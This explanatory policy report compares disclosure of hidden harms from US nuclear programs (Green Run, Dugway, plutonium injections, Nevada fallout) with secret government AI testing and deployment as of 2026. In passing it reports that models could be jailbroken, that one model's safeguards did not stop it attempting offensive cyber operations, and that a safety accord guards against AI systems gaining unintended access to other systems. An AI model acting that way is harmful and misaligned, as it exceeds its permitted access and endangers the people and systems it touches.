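# Disclosure of harms when governments run secret frontier technology programs

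## What does it mean to disclose harm from a secret program?

A secret program is one whose existence, purpose, methods or results a government classifies in whole or in part, whether an agency or a contractor runs it. Disclosing harm from such a program means telling people who can act on it about an injury or a danger. Early on December 3, 1949, operators at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington state released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine from a smokestack so that the US Air Force could practice detecting similar Soviet plants. Officials kept the experiment, known as the Green Run, classified until 1986.

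Representatives of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission (the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear weapons production) and General Electric, the contractor at Hanford, had agreed to the release at a meeting that October. A large crew later went out to measure radioactivity on plants, in animals and in water, but nobody told the surrounding towns and farms. According to the National Park Service's *The Green Run* (2023), the iodine reached vegetation from Kettle Falls, in the north of the state, to Klamath Falls in Oregon. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), the presidential inquiry that examined the release in 1994-95, judged the likely health effects too small to distinguish from other disease. The release put the downwinders, people who lived where the wind carried fallout or plant emissions, at risk without their knowledge, though perhaps nobody fell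 ill from that one night.

The American nuclear program produced many documented cases like this one. The same question now arises over artificial intelligence systems that governments build or run in classified programs.

### Who can make something secret, and who can see it

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people with security clearances because its release could damage national security. In the United States, the rules come mostly from the president. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), a legal overview for members of Congress, traces the practice to an order that Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940 and notes that the standards have often changed when a new president took office. The current order is Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), available from the Information Security Oversight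 Office, the unit of the National Archives that supervises the classification system.

Under that order, an official can classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or someone must have produced it by or for the government. The information must fall under one of eight subjects, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security. And the official must be able to describe the damage that its release could reasonably be expected to cause. One of the eight subjects is the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and an account of how a system hurt somebody will often also describe a vulnerability.

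The expected damage also sets the level. Confidential information would cause damage, Secret information serious damage and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave" damage.

Few people have the power to make these decisions from scratch. In the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), 19 agencies reported 1,661 people with this power: 694 who could classify up to Top Secret, 963 up to Secret and 4 at Confidential only. Far more people do derivative classification, in which anyone who summarizes or reuses classified material, or follows a written classification guide, must carry the marking over to the new document. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* reports that the last government-wide count, for 2017, was 58,501 original decisions and 49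 million derivative ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. The government has published no totals since, because the agencies' figures were too poor to use.

Whether a report of an injury is classified probably depends less on a considered judgment about that injury than on a classification guide that someone wrote earlier with other things in mind. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine such guides in fiscal 2024 and found all but one deficient in some respect.

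The order bars officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law or an administrative error, or to spare anyone embarrassment. They are supposed to leave information unclassified when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, but the order expressly denies anyone a right to enforce this in court. People with access can challenge a marking they think is wrong, but that does little to help a farmer who does not know the document exists.

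To see classified information, a person needs a clearance (a favorable decision on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the particular information, so a Top Secret clearance does not open every Top Secret file. The government restricts some material further through special access programs. Only a handful of senior officials can create one, and only when the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules for its classification level seem inadequate. They are supposed to keep the number of people with access reasonably small. Even the Information Security Oversight Office may get access for only its director and one other employee, or, in extremely sensitive cases, for the director alone.

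The same rules apply to contractors. A contractor's employee who produces information that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Nuclear information is the main exception because Congress wrote separate rules for it, beginning with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that officials have removed from the category. Ordinary information is open until an official classifies it, but new information that fits this definition is presumed classified from the moment it exists until the Department of Energy's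 director of classification decides otherwise, which is why it is called "born secret". It is never declassified automatically after a set time. Even a private person working without a government contract can in principle produce it.

Artificial intelligence has no comparable statute. A classified AI program falls under the president's order unless it touches on nuclear weapons, and a later president can rewrite the order's terms.

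### Five steps, any of which can fail

When a secret program causes harm, somebody has to notice it, record it, tell someone with the power to act, tell the affected people, and put it right. The affected people are those the program has harmed or put at risk, whether or not they know it.

Harm can be hard to notice, even for experts with instruments. In 1949 the scientists at Hanford could measure radioactive iodine on the grass, but they did not yet know that the iodine reaches people mainly through the milk of cows that graze there, or that children receive the most this way. One of them, Jack Healy, told ACHRE's investigators much later that Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, would have objected strongly to the Green Run had he known about the milk.

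A program can also detect and record a hazard without disclosing it. In 1946 Hanford's managers wanted to know how much iodine was building up in local livestock, but did not want farmers asking why. They sent a biologist, Karl Herde, whom two security agents introduced as Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. The cover story was that he was testing an instrument for judging the health and vigor of animals. Herde recalled holding the probe over an animal's thyroid while the owner was looking elsewhere. The team got its readings with the farmers' full cooperation and never told them what it was measuring.

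In other cases, the problem was poor records. ACHRE concluded that officials with a genuine security reason for secrecy often paid too little attention to making and keeping records that would let exposed people later work out what had happened to them. This failure is easy to overlook at the time because it does not hinder the program. But it can make the later steps impossible, since people who cannot show what dose they received may be unable to establish a claim.

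After the Green Run, Parker did, up to a point, tell people with the power to act. He wrote in his monthly report, which his superiors were entitled to read, that the risk had been "negligible", but that the results had come close enough to significant levels for his health staff to resist a repetition. A worker in a special access program may have very few people to tell, and nobody else can lawfully hear the details.

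Timing matters most to the people affected. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so less than a thousandth of the Green Run's iodine was left after three months. A warning in December 1949 could have let families change what they ate, stay indoors or leave for a while. They learned of the release in 1986. The disclosure delay, meaning the years between a harmful event and the time the affected people could learn of it, was about 36 years, and by then precautions were useless. Only the last step, putting it right, remained, and after so long that can only mean medical care, money, an apology or an honest account.

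In an emergency that poses an imminent threat to life, US rules allow an agency head to disclose classified information to people who have no clearance. But officials must share as little as possible with as few people as possible, and the information stays classified afterward. The provision seems better suited to briefing a local police chief than to warning everyone in a county.

### Telling one audience is not telling another

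Much confusion about disclosure comes from not saying who was told. An agency can truthfully say it disclosed an incident when it told only a cleared overseer, meaning a person or body outside the program that is allowed to see its secrets in order to check it, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general. Courts, the people affected, and the general public are separate audiences.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 were not a harm from a secret program, but the congressional inquiry into them shows how long disclosure to the public can lag behind disclosure to Congress. The House and Senate intelligence committees finished their joint report in 2002. The executive branch cleared three of its four parts for publication and held back the remaining 28 pages. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committees released those pages, with redactions, only after the intelligence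 agencies completed a declassification review in 2016. For about fourteen years, the members who wrote the report knew what those pages contained while the families of the dead did not.

That episode is not quite over. The separate 9/11 Commission left a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence briefings presidents had received on al-Qaeda, along with seventeen interview transcripts. Both were still classified in May 2026, although the commission had said it wanted them released, according to the *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) of the Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress set up in 2000.

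Cleared overseers can in theory disclose what they learn. Either intelligence committee may vote to disclose classified information it holds. The president then has five days to object, and the full chamber may have to decide. As of early 2023, the House had apparently used this procedure once, and the president then declassified the document himself, so the full House did not vote.

A court may likewise see records that it does not disclose. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can examine whether an agency properly classified a record it refuses to release. The judge may read the record in private and uphold the secrecy without the person who sued seeing any of it.

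Telling the public at large is also different from telling the affected people. On October 7, 1949, eight weeks before the Green Run, the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to release a pamphlet on how it handled radioactive waste. The pamphlet contained no specific numbers. People living beside the Hanford fence would have learned roughly what readers in Boston learned, but they also needed to know the date of any radioactive release, the wind direction and whether to drink the milk.

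### Hiding a program, a risk or an injury

A government may hide the program, the risk that the program poses, or an injury that has already occurred. A good reason to hide one does not automatically justify hiding the others.

The Army's radiological weapons tests at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah are a fair example of a hidden program. Between 1949 and 1952 the Army scattered roughly 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum there in sixty-five tests. The program appears to have stayed formally secret until 1974, and most of the public did not hear of it until 1993. Today an agency can even refuse to confirm or deny that records exist if their existence is classified.

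In the 1950s it was public knowledge that the Hanford plant made plutonium, but the contamination it caused remained secret. Albert Holland, the Atomic Energy Commission's acting medical adviser, had proposed going further in September 1947. In a memorandum found by ACHRE, he recommended classifying workers' claims and reports of injury where the material or process involved was secret, along with all documents that gave information on "known medical or public health hazards". Under that proposal, the government could have acknowledged a plant, and even that its work was dangerous, while keeping secret the evidence that it had injured someone.

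ACHRE made a related distinction between secrecy about the existence of a risk, the purpose behind it, and the means that create it. In the atomic bomb tests, for example, the design of the bombs and many of the tests' purposes were secret, but in many cases officials told the public that something hazardous was going to happen.

There are still serious reasons for secrecy beyond officials' wish to avoid trouble. Until someone fixes the flaw, a report on how a system failed also shows adversaries how to make it fail again, and the second failure may well hurt more people than the report would have helped. Disclosure can also reveal a government's strengths. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, DiMolfetta (2026) quoted a former official who said reckless declassification could expose working cyber exploits (ways of breaking into a system through its flaws), damage relations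 with foreign governments, and lead to deaths. The Defense Department had made a similar argument about the waste pamphlet, objecting that any description of Hanford's methods for reducing contamination might help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. Even ACHRE, which was generally critical of secrecy, accepted that publicizing the purposes of the Green Run could have led to Soviet countermeasures.

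Substances found in a sick animal or worker may also show which materials a plant handles. Under the current order, officials may classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something sensitive.

The argument is nonetheless much stronger for some facts than for others, and it weakens with time. The hardest cases are those in which the same measurement would be useful to both the public and an adversary. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to public fishing because of contamination from Hanford. Others pointed out that someone could use the contamination figures to work out how much plutonium the plant was making, which was a secret worth protecting. They also worried about public relations. Hanford published neither the figures nor a warning about the fish until many years later, though a notice closing a stretch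 of river would have revealed much less to Moscow than the figures.

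## Which AI work do governments already do in secret?

As of the end of 2026, two kinds of secret AI work are well documented: US agencies test private companies' models against a classified benchmark, and the US military runs some of those models on classified networks. Much less is public about models trained or adapted on classified data. There seems to be no public evidence that any government, including China's, has secretly trained its own frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of its time.

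Nearly all the evidence is American. This probably has more to do with US presidents publishing many of their orders, and members of Congress publishing their complaints, than with how much secret work each country does.

### Testing company models

The U.S. government's main AI testing unit is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. For most of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though NIST calls it CAISSI in its latest notices. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

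This testing was never fully open, though CAISI published some of its assessments. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI also oversees a rapid-response group with members from the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency (NSA). That group had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

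On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the NSA, the military's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, the leading role in one kind of testing.

The process starts with a benchmark, a standard set of tests. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified one that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. It does not test for other dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The three agencies are not equally able to do this work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

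Officials then set a threshold, and the order defines a "covered frontier model" only as one that crosses it. The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

The last part covers government access to models. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

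The order does not require anyone to tell the public anything, including which models the government tested, what it found, or whether a model crossed the threshold. Agencies may share assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order is not entirely clear about who decides what is appropriate. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could refer to the sharing or only to the threshold. In a letter that his office published with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, took the phrase to include the sharing.

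The order also creates a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches, which is the closest thing in it to a public warning. The clearinghouse could protect a hospital's computers without anyone explaining which model had found the vulnerability. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a person harmed by a model that the NSA had already tested could not sue under it.

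Ten days after the order, the government acted on a risk it had not fully explained in public. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign persons, and Anthropic withdrew them from all users. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's policy, attributes the decision to reports that users could jailbreak the models, or get around their safeguards. Its account of Lutnick's order relies on a reportedly leaked version of his letter. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable on June 30. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI seemed to have tested the model days before it went offline, though the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

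### A framework that officials finished and did not publish

The White House met its August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework but would not disclose the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. Officials can decline to publish an unclassified document without having to show that its release would do any damage.

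OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House's AI safety framework. The White House then invited AI companies to review the finished version and scheduled a staff-level meeting for August 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The next day, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described the safety measures under discussion as secret. It also reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" while technology companies pitched ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. Two days later, Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reported that many details of the process, which could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, were still confidential. The framework was still unpublished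 on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. Publishing it could let adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect, as Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to score just below the threshold. But Hickok objects that the secrecy goes much further than this argument supports. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently. She also says the public cannot get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. This is probably true of the classified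 parts, but the order does not exempt the unclassified framework from the Freedom of Information Act.

In a letter to Trump, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organizations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, made a narrower request (ARI, 2026). They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of its review framework, but asked it to publish the review's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller laboratories and leave Congress to write AI law without seeing the administration's own rules. On security grounds, the request seems right to me, because an adversary would learn very little from a rule on how long the government may hold a model.

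The administration did publish one agreement with the industry. On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump told agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It also covers protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January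 dates for control standards and board reviews.

Outside auditors could well catch problems that a company's own staff miss. But the accord's signatories are companies, and the auditors will work for the companies that hire them, so an agency that built or ran its own model would not be covered.

### Findings the government stopped publishing

On June 9, a week after the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to the summary of the Journal's account in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and CAISI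 would keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department had removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The objections came from both parties. In his letter, Senator Budd supported the NSA's work on AI but asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible, partly because its findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

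CAISI continued to publish some assessments. NIST lists three later ones, two of which cover GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August. CAISI carried out the third jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute, and it appears to be the July assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the Kimi K3 assessment, the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. All three assessments therefore seem to concern Chinese models, and CAISI does not appear to have published a comparable assessment of an American model since June.

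Even the assessments of Chinese models have become narrower. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. Khanna (2026) pointed out that the administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations "as appropriate".

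The public can still learn about flaws in American models if the companies choose to publish them. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from CAISI. Secrecy may not be the only reason for the lack of CAISI findings, since the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding.

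The Pentagon gave AI as the reason for withdrawing its weapons-testing reports, which cover weapons in general. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983, checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions before the military buys them in quantity. On July 30, 2026, it removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) includes a defense official's fuller explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American military vulnerabilities.

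The worry is reasonable, since AI has made it much easier to piece together individually harmless facts. But the same reasoning would justify withdrawing almost any public record of how a military system failed. Withdrawal also does little to protect reports that anyone could have copied over the past 25 years. On August 17, people who knew the exact addresses could still open many of the files on the Pentagon's website, and POGO has published links to all of those it found.

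The removal may also be illegal. The law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report, and another statute requires the Pentagon to post reports of this kind on a public website. A letter to the defense secretary from Senator Warren's office (2026), which Representative Donald Norcross also signed, cited the first law in asking for the reports back. The letter also drew on a GAO audit of the office after the Pentagon cut the office's authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30. GAO found an increased risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". This is a worse problem for disclosure than taking reports offline, because findings that were never made can't be released later.

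### Company models on classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The fact sheet accompanied National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on June 5 to direct military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors.

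Here the existence of the program is public, and often the model is too. Outsiders cannot see what an analyst asked the model, what it produced, who relied on the output or what happened next. If the model misidentified a building and somebody acted on the mistake, published safety tests of the same model would not reveal it, and the company might not know unless the agency told it.

The administration argues that advanced AI can protect troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. It says commanders and agency heads remain accountable, and that it will never use AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans. A civilian abroad or a person under surveillance would have no obvious way to check these promises about conduct inside the chain of command.

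One provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on without prior approval. The rule is meant to prevent a vendor from switching off a tool in the middle of an operation. As worded, though, it would also require a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in a deployed model to get permission before fixing it.

The provision followed a dispute over how much say a vendor should have. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo. A vendor's terms of use are a weak check on secret work because the vendor may never learn of a violation, but they are one of the few checks that someone outside the government controls.

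### Models trained on classified data

Summarizing a secret report does not change a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), but training on secret reports does, and the model may later reproduce parts of them. The government would then have to protect the model itself as a secret. Outside researchers could not test it, so a fault that appeared only after the classified training could go unnoticed outside the program.

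It is unclear how far this has gone. The memorandum tells agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for their missions, and to build high-security computing facilities that can run future AI systems at scale. The White House summary does not specify whether adapting a model includes training it on classified records. Companies had already begun to customize models for this market. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refused less often when handling classified material. Such customization does not necessarily require secret training data.

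### Programs a government builds itself

In a state-run AI program, a government builds, trains or operates an AI system, or directs others to do so. The most prominent public example in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, so that researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents on problems in energy, basic science and national security.

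Much of this is open. The order is public, and so was the first official meeting with industry that December. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, met Energy Secretary Chris Wright and other officials. But the Department of Energy also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so a mission that is public as a whole could still produce Restricted Data, which is classified from the moment it is created.

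The Genesis Mission is not known to have produced a general model that rivals the companies' best. In China, too, the strongest models that outsiders know about come from companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and others have released the weights of many of these models, so CAISI could test them. This does not rule out a secret government model in either country. Training one would take enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. But the Hanford plant was also hard to hide, and its neighbors still did not know what its stacks were releasing.

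The America First Policy Institute argues that the government, too, knows too little about companies' undisclosed models. It estimates that, as of early 2026, the leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of their released ones, and that officials had no view into the work of some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model. This is weak evidence against the existence of a secret U.S. government model better than the companies' best, because the institute's researchers would presumably not know about one. Under the institute's three proposals, companies would give agencies access to their undisclosed models or report on them regularly to offices such as the NSA and the Treasury, but none of the proposals includes telling the public.

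## What brought hidden nuclear harms to light, and how long did it take?

Surviving records show when each of four hazards of the American nuclear program arose and when the people exposed could learn of it. The wait was about 35 years or longer in every case. Outsiders started most of the disclosures. Residents asked for documents, reporters read them, and members of Congress ordered studies. In 1993 a cabinet secretary chose to release much more.

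### The Green Run

The Green Run took its name from "green" fuel, meaning fuel that had cooled only briefly. Hanford made plutonium by irradiating uranium in reactors and then dissolving the fuel in acid. By 1949 operators commonly let the fuel cool for 90 to 100 days first, which left less than one two-thousandth of its iodine-131. For the Green Run, ACHRE found, they dissolved it after only 16 days, when about a quarter of the iodine remained. They also did not use the scrubbers that normally removed an estimated 90 percent of the iodine from the exhaust.

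The plan called for weather that would keep the plume aloft and dilute it before it reached the ground. On the evening of December 2, Jack Healy decided to go ahead although those conditions had not arrived. The plume hung over the local area for several days before a storm carried it north-northeast. Some readings on vegetation reached 400 times the level that experts then thought would injure livestock if it persisted. Mark Goodman, a research analyst who studied the releases for ACHRE, attributed the small risk to residents largely to luck. The release happened to take place in winter, when dairy cows were not grazing on the contaminated pastures.

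The Air Force probably didn't learn much. Its aircraft detected the gases more than 100 miles away, but ACHRE found no mention of the experiment in the classified histories of the Air Force's atomic intelligence work. Goodman found no evidence in the available documents that anyone had weighed the risks against the benefits.

The secret began to emerge after activists made a broad request for records of Hanford's early operations. In February 1986 the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages. Local residents and reporters, including Karen Dorn Steele of the *Spokesman-Review* in Spokane, combed through them. ACHRE credits that search with turning up the cryptic name "Green Run", which referred to an experiment the department had not announced.

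Even then, the fullest account, a 1950 report that Healy helped write, emerged in stages as members of the public filed freedom-of-information requests and ACHRE made its own inquiries. According to Goodman, the government acknowledged the release's intelligence purpose only in 1993, so Hanford's neighbors waited about 43 years to learn why it had happened.

The Green Run accounted for only a small part of the radioactive iodine that Hanford released without the public's knowledge. Between 1944 and 1947, routine plutonium production there released nearly 685,000 curies, more than eighty times as much. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) observed that routine operations often exposed the public to far greater risks than deliberate tests did. Disclosing only the experiments would have left out most of the exposure.

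After 1986, Senator John Glenn asked Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), whether there had been other secret releases. In 1993 the GAO reported twelve more. Further searches by the Defense and Energy departments raised the number to several hundred, all between 1944 and the 1960s. Nearly 250 of them were explosive tests of bomb components near Los Alamos that scattered radioactive lanthanum.

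### The Dugway tests

Most of the public also first heard of the radiological weapons tests at Dugway through GAO's report. Goodman dates the disclosure a year later, to 1994. The Dugway files, unlike Hanford's, record a long argument inside the government over whether to tell people, and those who favored telling them lost every important decision.

In August 1948, a panel of civilian experts and officials who oversaw the research concluded that the existence of the radiological warfare program should be unclassified. The Atomic Energy Commission's medical advisers had pointed out that garbled accounts of such warfare were already appearing in nearly every Sunday supplement. The next year, the University of Utah's president worried that prospectors searching the state for uranium with Geiger counters might find the test site. Joseph Hamilton, the Berkeley scientist who chaired the safety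 panel for the tests, took up this concern and proposed a public announcement, but officials refused. Robert LeBaron, chair of the Defense Department's liaison committee to the commission, also refused when the Army's Chemical Corps, which ran the tests, asked again.

The documented reasons for secrecy were mostly about public reaction. A briefing memorandum for President Truman called the risk "negligible" but warned of an adverse reaction from people who lacked "a true understanding of radiological hazards". ACHRE found no available document that explicitly argued that knowledge of the program's outline would endanger national security, though it allowed that officials might have had unrecorded reasons. Goodman saw no sign of a national security motive at all.

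The end of formal secrecy did not help the people nearby much either. According to a later Energy Department list, the Atomic Energy Commission declassified the subject of offensive radiological warfare in 1951. The Defense Department apparently followed more than two decades later. Neither step alerted the public, because declassification lets people look at records but does not tell them there is something to look for.

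ACHRE judged the likely health effects slight here too. One reason was that the program lost its funding and most of its supporters before the Chemical Corps could carry out a test planned for 1953. That test would have used 100,000 curies, nearly eight times the total scattered in all the earlier tests.

### The plutonium injections

By the spring of 1945, urine samples suggested that some workers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, were nearing the safety limit for plutonium in their bodies. The limit was based on animal studies, and the laboratory's health staff wanted human data. Over the next two years, doctors injected plutonium into 18 patients at Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and the University of California. Most of the patients apparently did not know they were part of an experiment. ACHRE found no evidence that the plutonium made any of them ill, so the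 main wrong that officials hid was using people without their consent.

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb program in January 1947. ACHRE concluded that the commission kept the injections secret for reasons not directly related to national security. According to Goodman, the researchers wanted to publish a paper in an official history, and officials classified the draft solely because it might expose the government to lawsuits. The commission's insurance branch then gained a formal role in deciding what to declassify.

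The injections came to light three times. *Radiation Redux* (Puchalla, 1994) traced the first report to a newsletter in 1976. The second was *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, 1986), a staff report that Representative Edward Markey released in October 1986. It covered three decades of radiation experiments on at least 695 people. Neither publication named any of the 18 patients, and neither drew much attention.

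The third case began in July 1987, when Eileen Welsome, a new reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, was reading declassified documents about waste dumps at the local Air Force base and noticed a footnote that mentioned plutonium experiments on humans. High Country News' *Tiny reporter at a small paper writes a big story* records her editor's reply: "Great story, Eileen, but we hired you as the neighborhoods reporter." She worked on it off and on for five years, and in 1992 she identified the patient whom the researchers had called CAL-3. The *Tribune*, which had a circulation of 35,000, then paid lawyers to press her freedom-of-information requests. In November 1993 it published a 44-page series that named five of the patients, all of whom were dead.

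CAL-3 was Elmer Allen, a Black railroad porter from Italy, Texas. Doctors injected him with plutonium on July 18, 1947, and amputated his leg for what they believed was cancer. According to The Nation's *The Plutonium Files*, he told a friend that the doctors had put a "germ cancer" in his leg, and he died in 1991 knowing nothing of his role in the experiments. The Seattle Times' *Traced* (1993) reports instead that Allen said he had received a secret plutonium injection and was declared paranoid for it. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, nobody in authority ever confirmed to him what had happened.

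Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary read about the patients just as she was starting her Openness Initiative to declassify her department's Cold War records. The first release, in December 1993, revealed 204 previously unannounced nuclear tests. Goodman recalled that the newspaper's findings shocked O'Leary, who called for an outside investigation and persuaded President Clinton to set up ACHRE.

The government responded within weeks to a story that had already been in print for 17 years. Naming people probably mattered a good deal, since readers could now follow five particular lives. The Cold War had also ended, as ACHRE noted in explaining how the inquiry came about, and an official who opened the files in 1976 or 1986 would have taken a much greater risk. The evidence does not show how much each factor contributed.

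### Fallout from the Nevada tests

The government tested atomic weapons above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. It could not hide the explosions, and the public often had notice of them, but people downwind could not find out how much radiation they had received.

According to the chairman of a U.S. Senate hearing in October 1997, Congress passed a law in 1982 directing the Department of Health and Human Services to develop ways of estimating the public's exposure, the doses to people's thyroids, and the resulting risk of thyroid cancer. The law covered people across the country as well as those near the test site. The National Cancer Institute did the work and published its estimates in 1997, 15 years after the law and at least 35 years after the last of the tests.

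Secrecy explains only part of that delay. Scientists had to reconstruct doses from old measurements of fallout, wind and milk supplies, which is slow work even with full access to the records. Congress ordered a study, but it took so long that people exposed as children were middle-aged by the time it was published.

### How long each delay was, and who could still benefit

Each delay in this table runs until the affected people, or their families, could learn the main fact.

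| Harm or hazard | When it happened | What opened it | When people could learn | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Run | December 1949 | Activists' requests, then reporters and residents | 1986 | About 36 years |
| Plutonium injections | 1945–47 | A reporter using freedom-of-information requests | 1993 | 46 to 48 years |
| Dugway tests | 1949–52 | A senator's request to GAO | 1993 | 41 to 44 years |
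| Nevada fallout doses | 1951–62 | An act of Congress | 1997 | 35 to 46 years |

All four disclosures came too late for precautions, so their value depended on whether the people exposed were still alive to use the information.

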